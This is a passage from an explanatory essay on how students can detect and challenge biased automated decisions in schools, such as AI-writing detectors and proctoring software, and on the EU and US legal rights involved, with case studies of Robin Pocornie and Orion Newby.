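A trial planned in China would avoid several of these problems. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, registered it in March. It will include about 3,000 students in some 60 classes, and the researchers will randomly choose which classes get a 45-minute lesson from their regular teacher. Students will then do tasks such as fact-checking AI-generated text, with a chance to win school supplies, and the researchers will test them again three months later. However, the lesson is meant to turn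 students into "active AI collaborators", so even a clear result would provide little evidence about contesting a biased system.

A trial of critical AI literacy could use the same design with a different task. Half the classes would get critical lessons and the other half would get ordinary AI lessons of the same length, so extra time on AI couldn't explain the result. Three months later, every student would submit two practice essays, one typed and one handwritten, to marking software that the researchers had set to take two marks off anything handwritten. The penalty is a harmless stand-in for bias against a group, because every student submits both kinds of essay and neither mark counts towards a grade.

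Students could accept each mark, appeal against it or ask for more information, such as how other students' essays were marked, because a student can't detect a pattern from her own marks alone. Teachers who didn't know which lessons a student had taken would decide her appeal. The researchers would count how many wrong marks students challenged and got corrected, and how many fair marks they challenged, since students who appeal against everything haven't learned to recognise bias.

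The trial would need many classes. Students who share a teacher tend to behave alike, so 25 students from one class tell researchers less than 25 from different classes. The usual correction divides the number of students by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. If ρ is 0.15, the design effect for classes of 25 is 4.6, so 1,500 students in 60 classes give about as much information as 1,500/4.6, or about 326, students assigned individually. If 30% of students with ordinary lessons appealed against the incorrect mark, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with critical lessons. It would probably miss a rise to 35%.

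Doubling the number of classes would let researchers detect a rise to about 40%, but doubling the size of each class would barely help, because 3,000 students in 60 classes would provide only about as much information as 360 students sampled independently. The Chinese trial has classes of about 50, so its results may be less precise than one would expect from 3,000 students.

Practice essays can't show what students would do when a decision counts, but real mistakes may be too rare to study in a trial. If 2% of 1,500 students received a wrong automated decision in a year, a trial with two equal groups would have only about 15 of them in each. Researchers could still interview those 30 students to find out whether they knew software was involved, whom they asked for help and whether anyone corrected the mistake.

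## How a student can challenge an automated decision

To challenge a decision that software helped to make, a student has to find out that software was involved, get her data and the school's reasons, compare her case with others, and appeal to someone who can change the result. If that fails, she can go to a regulator or a court. A challenge can fail at any step, often because the school or the software company has the information the student needs.

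### Finding out what the software did

A student usually finds out when a detector flags her essay, because the teacher has to raise the accusation with her. But if software places her in a remedial course or leaves her off an adviser's list, she may never learn that it scored her. The former Wisconsin students The Markup interviewed hadn't known that their state scored them.

A student can find out whether software played a part in a decision by asking whether any software produced a score, flag or recommendation about her, which product it was and who saw the result. If she asks only whether a computer made the decision, the school can truthfully say that a person did, even if that person relied on software.

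The student then needs the data and reasons behind the decision. For a dropout flag, that means her score, the threshold, the facts the model used and what staff do about flagged students. Factual errors are the easiest to correct. For example, if the school recorded two weeks in hospital as truancy, she can challenge that record without disputing the algorithm. For a detector, she needs its report and the school's written policy on what counts as proof.

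In the United States, the federal privacy law FERPA lets parents see a child's education records within 45 days of asking, and the right passes to the student at 18 or when she starts college. But the law doesn't require the school to explain how a model turned those records into a score. The school may not know, because the companies that make these models often keep their methods secret.

### Gathering comparisons

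To get a single accusation of AI use withdrawn, a student mostly needs evidence about her own work, such as drafts, notes or a document's editing history. She could also ask the teacher to run something she wrote by hand in class through the same detector. If the detector labels that as AI-written too, it is probably unreliable for her writing.

To show bias, a student needs other students' results, which she normally can't see. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic, had this problem. Students often took exams at home at the time. They had to install the proctoring software Proctorio and pass several checks before they could see the questions, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023). In one check, the software looked for the student's face through the webcam.

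The anti-cheating software had trouble finding Pocornie's face. DUB's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* reports that she got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and that the software sometimes threw her out of an exam. She had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023).

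Pocornie suspected that she had trouble logging in because of her skin colour, and she complained to the university. The university replied that other students had also had trouble and that skin colour was not the cause, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023).

The first half of that reply could be true even if the software were badly biased. Suppose it fails to find the faces of 5% of light-skinned students and 15% of dark-skinned ones. At a university with 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned students, it would fail for 45 light-skinned students and 15 dark-skinned ones. Three-quarters of the students affected would be light-skinned, but a dark-skinned student would be three times as likely to be affected. Only the university or the company can compare the rates to tell whether this is happening.

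Pocornie took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. In December 2022, the institute issued an interim ruling in her favour. It cited research showing that facial recognition software generally performs worse on people with darker skin, and found that the university's arguments did not outweigh this. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university had given no information about other students' average login times, and that an outside study for Proctorio was not public. The university had ten weeks to refute the suspicion of discrimination or it would lose the case.

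This put the burden of proof on the side that had the records. European discrimination law generally shifts the burden this way once someone has shown facts that suggest discrimination. The research was enough to raise a suspicion, but it was indirect evidence. Facial recognition identifies whose face is in a picture, while Pocornie's error messages suggest that Proctorio failed at the simpler task of detecting a face at all. General research also can't establish the error rate of one product at one university.

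On 17 October 2023, the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. The ruling settled her case but did not establish whether Proctorio works equally well on every skin tone. In the invented example, about 5 of the 15 dark-skinned students would have had trouble even if the software had failed them at the same rate as light-skinned students. A student can therefore be right that a system is biased but unable to show that bias caused her own problem.

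The institute did find that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. In its own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam said more mildly that it had not handled the complaint with sufficient care. The institute's rulings are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages.

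### Appealing to someone who can change the result

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision and has the power to reverse it. Sometimes a conversation is enough, as when Ostovitz's teacher accepted that she hadn't used AI. But a college's appeals process may not give the student a real second hearing.

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York State, wrote a history paper that his professor checked with Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%, according to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*. After a hearing, the university recorded a violation of its academic integrity code. It ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, Newsday reported. Newby, who has disabilities, said he did the work himself with help from tutors.

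Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that its software attributes to AI, not the probability that the student cheated, so even a score of 100% does not make cheating certain. A low false positive rate can also mislead an appeals panel, because when few students cheat, a large share of the flags can still be wrong.

Newby's appeal within the university failed. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* says that the administrator who made the original decision also handled the appeal. Newby's parents hired a lawyer, and he sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for asking a court to review an institution's decision. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber called the university's finding and its denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", according to Newsday, and ordered the university to clear his record.

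CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby did not use AI. According to the law firm LCW, the court ruled more narrowly that the university acted without a rational basis and did not substantially follow its own procedures. The narrower version is more useful to other students because it is hard to prove that you wrote an essay, but showing that a college broke its own rules takes only the rules and a record of what happened. Newby also didn't have to show that Turnitin was biased against any group.

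Other students have won without going to court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F given after an accusation of using AI. A lawsuit can also publicly link a student's name to the accusation. *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (Reason, 2026) reports that a University of Michigan student who is suing over discipline for AI use may not do so anonymously.

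### What European law offers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so a detector's score for a student's essay is probably personal data too.

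Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to review it and can contest it. Because of the word "solely", a school can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply if a teacher made the final decision. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a school that punishes nearly every student a detector flags, even if a teacher formally approves each punishment.

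In 2025 the court also ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must let the person understand which of her data the system used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough. One way to meet the requirement is to explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, a student in a remedial course might be told that she would have got into the college-level course if her maths grade had been a B.

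The EU's AI Act adds rules for the software itself. It classes educational software as high-risk if it is used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, decide what level of education someone should get, or watch for cheating during tests. These categories cover most essay scoring, placement and proctoring software. It is less clear whether they cover a detector that a teacher uses on homework, since homework may not count as a test.

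Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Schools will have to tell students when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A student will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects her, even if a person made the final choice. That right would close much of the gap in Article 22.

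But students can't use these rules yet, because EU lawmakers postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One ban has applied since February 2025. Schools may not use AI to infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a webcam-based boredom detector would generally be illegal.

### Disparate impact in American schools

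Suppose an American school gives a zero for any homework that a detector flags, and the detector flags 8% of honest essays by Hispanic students and 2% of those by everyone else. Although nobody intended this, a student in Europe could call it indirect discrimination, which is illegal on grounds of ethnic origin unless the school can justify it. The American term is disparate impact.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in schools that receive federal money. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also covered policies with a discriminatory effect. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights could investigate whether a policy harmed one racial group more than others. If so, the school had to show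 that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available. With the detector, an obvious alternative would be to look at a student's drafts before giving her a zero.

Students couldn't enforce these regulations in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Students depended on the government to enforce the regulations for them.

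On 24 July 2026, the U.S. Department of Education removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, as the Justice Department had done with its own in December 2025. The Department of Education says the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation and effectively made schools "engage in racial balancing". In its formal notice, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), it also says the change fits the original meaning of Title VI, avoids constitutional problems and lowers schools' costs.

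The Education Department has a reasonable legal argument, since the Supreme Court said in *Sandoval* that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination. Its claim about demographic data is weaker, because a school could defend a policy as necessary. In *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026), Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, says the Obama-era office sometimes investigated unequal discipline and found no unjustified impact.

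Critics say the change will leave harm uncorrected because intent is hard to prove, and 60 civil rights and education organisations condemned the change. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that the regulations had influenced schools even when enforcement was weak, because schools wrote their policies with the rules in mind. The department also thinks schools changed their behaviour out of fear of enforcement, but it sees this as the problem. Critics also object that the rule took effect without public comment, which ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) calls an unusual step for a major change.

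### The withdrawn guidance on AI

In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's civil rights office published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its first guidance on discrimination and AI, according to K-12 Dive. One of its 21 examples closely resembles the detector disputes. A teacher runs a class's book reports through a free detector that makes many more mistakes on essays by non-native speakers. It wrongly flags the only two English learners in the class, and the teacher fails them. When a parent appeals, the principal accepts the detector's result. According to the guidance, the office would probably have reason to investigate.

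On 3 December 2026, the department withdrew 118 guidance documents, including this one (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). It called the documents "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary", and the education secretary, Linda McMahon, said the effort would return decisions to state and local leaders (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). One expert expects the withdrawal to confuse schools (quoted in Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*).

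The guidance never had the force of law, so its withdrawal doesn't by itself legalize anything. But parents have lost a federal document they could show to a principal who trusted a detector too much.

Two other examples in the guidance describe complaints that may still succeed. In one, dropout software uses students' race as an input, and an assistant principal keeps the flagged students out of college visits. In the other, a school bases punishments on a risk score trained on its own discriminatory discipline records. The software isn't given students' race, and the principal tells parents that this makes it less biased than a person. The guidance treated both as possible cases of treating similar students differently because of race, rather than as disparate impact. The first complaint is probably stronger today because the software uses race directly. In the second, the parents would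 need evidence beyond unequal scores.

### Which American claims remain

A student can still complain to the department, or sue, over intentional discrimination. If a teacher checks White students' drafts after a flag but immediately gives Hispanic students a zero, that is different treatment, however accurate the detector is. The July rule changed only the regulations on race, colour and national origin, so a student whose disability makes proctoring software flag her movements could still bring a complaint under disability law.

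Colleges may still have duties concerning unintended effects under state law, according to Nixon Peabody, in states including California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Students can also challenge an unfair procedure, as Newby did. The July rule may not last, since Nixon Peabody expects opponents to challenge it in court, partly over the lack of public comment.

| | European Union | United States |
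|---|---|---|
| Seeing your own data | Yes, normally within a month | Yes for education records, within 45 days |
| Getting an explanation | For solely automated decisions now, and for more decisions from December 2027 | No general federal right |
| Unintended harm to an ethnic group | Illegal unless the school can justify it | No longer enforced by the Education Department under Title VI, but some state laws may apply |
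| Getting a person to review the decision | A right in many solely automated decisions | Depends mostly on the school's rules and state law |

European students have stronger formal rights, but Pocornie's dispute over exams during the pandemic was not decided until 2023, and the ruling was not binding. Newby won a binding order even though he had no comparable right to an explanation.

### Who should carry the burden

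Critics of teaching students to contest decisions can argue that it shifts work from the school that chose the software to the children it is used to judge. A 13-year-old shouldn't have to learn discrimination law because her school bought a bad detector. A school might even take a lack of complaints as evidence that the software works.

Relying on appeals can also create bias where there was none. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 native speakers and 20 English learners, from groups of the same size, and every student who appeals succeeds. If half of the native speakers appeal but only a tenth of the English learners do, because they find it harder to object, 10 wrong accusations will stand against native speakers and 18 against English learners. Unlike Newby's parents, many families also can't hire a lawyer.

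Pocornie hoped her case would make clear that public institutions must check a system for discrimination before using it, NL Times reported. Hans de Zwart of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, pointed out that universities could simply have a person check students over a video call.

Institutions often act only when someone challenges them, so a student who waits for her school to find its own mistakes may graduate before it does. Adelphi stood by its decision until a judge overruled it, and the English authorities dropped the 2020 grades after students protested. Wisconsin's education department had known since 2021 that its dropout predictions were unfair, but it kept the system running until 2023.

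This is a good reason to teach students how to object, but it doesn't excuse schools from checking their software. Objecting also works less well where nobody can force a school to answer. Now that the Education Department no longer pursues unintended discrimination under Title VI, American families will have to contest more of these decisions themselves, with fewer ways to make a school respond.

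Schools could make appeals much easier for students. They could tell students whenever software contributes to a decision, delay any penalty until the appeal is decided, and assign the appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision. They could also treat a successful appeal as a sign that the software may have made other mistakes. In the example with 40 wrongly flagged students, the school would review the other 39 cases after the first successful appeal, including those of the English learners who never complained.
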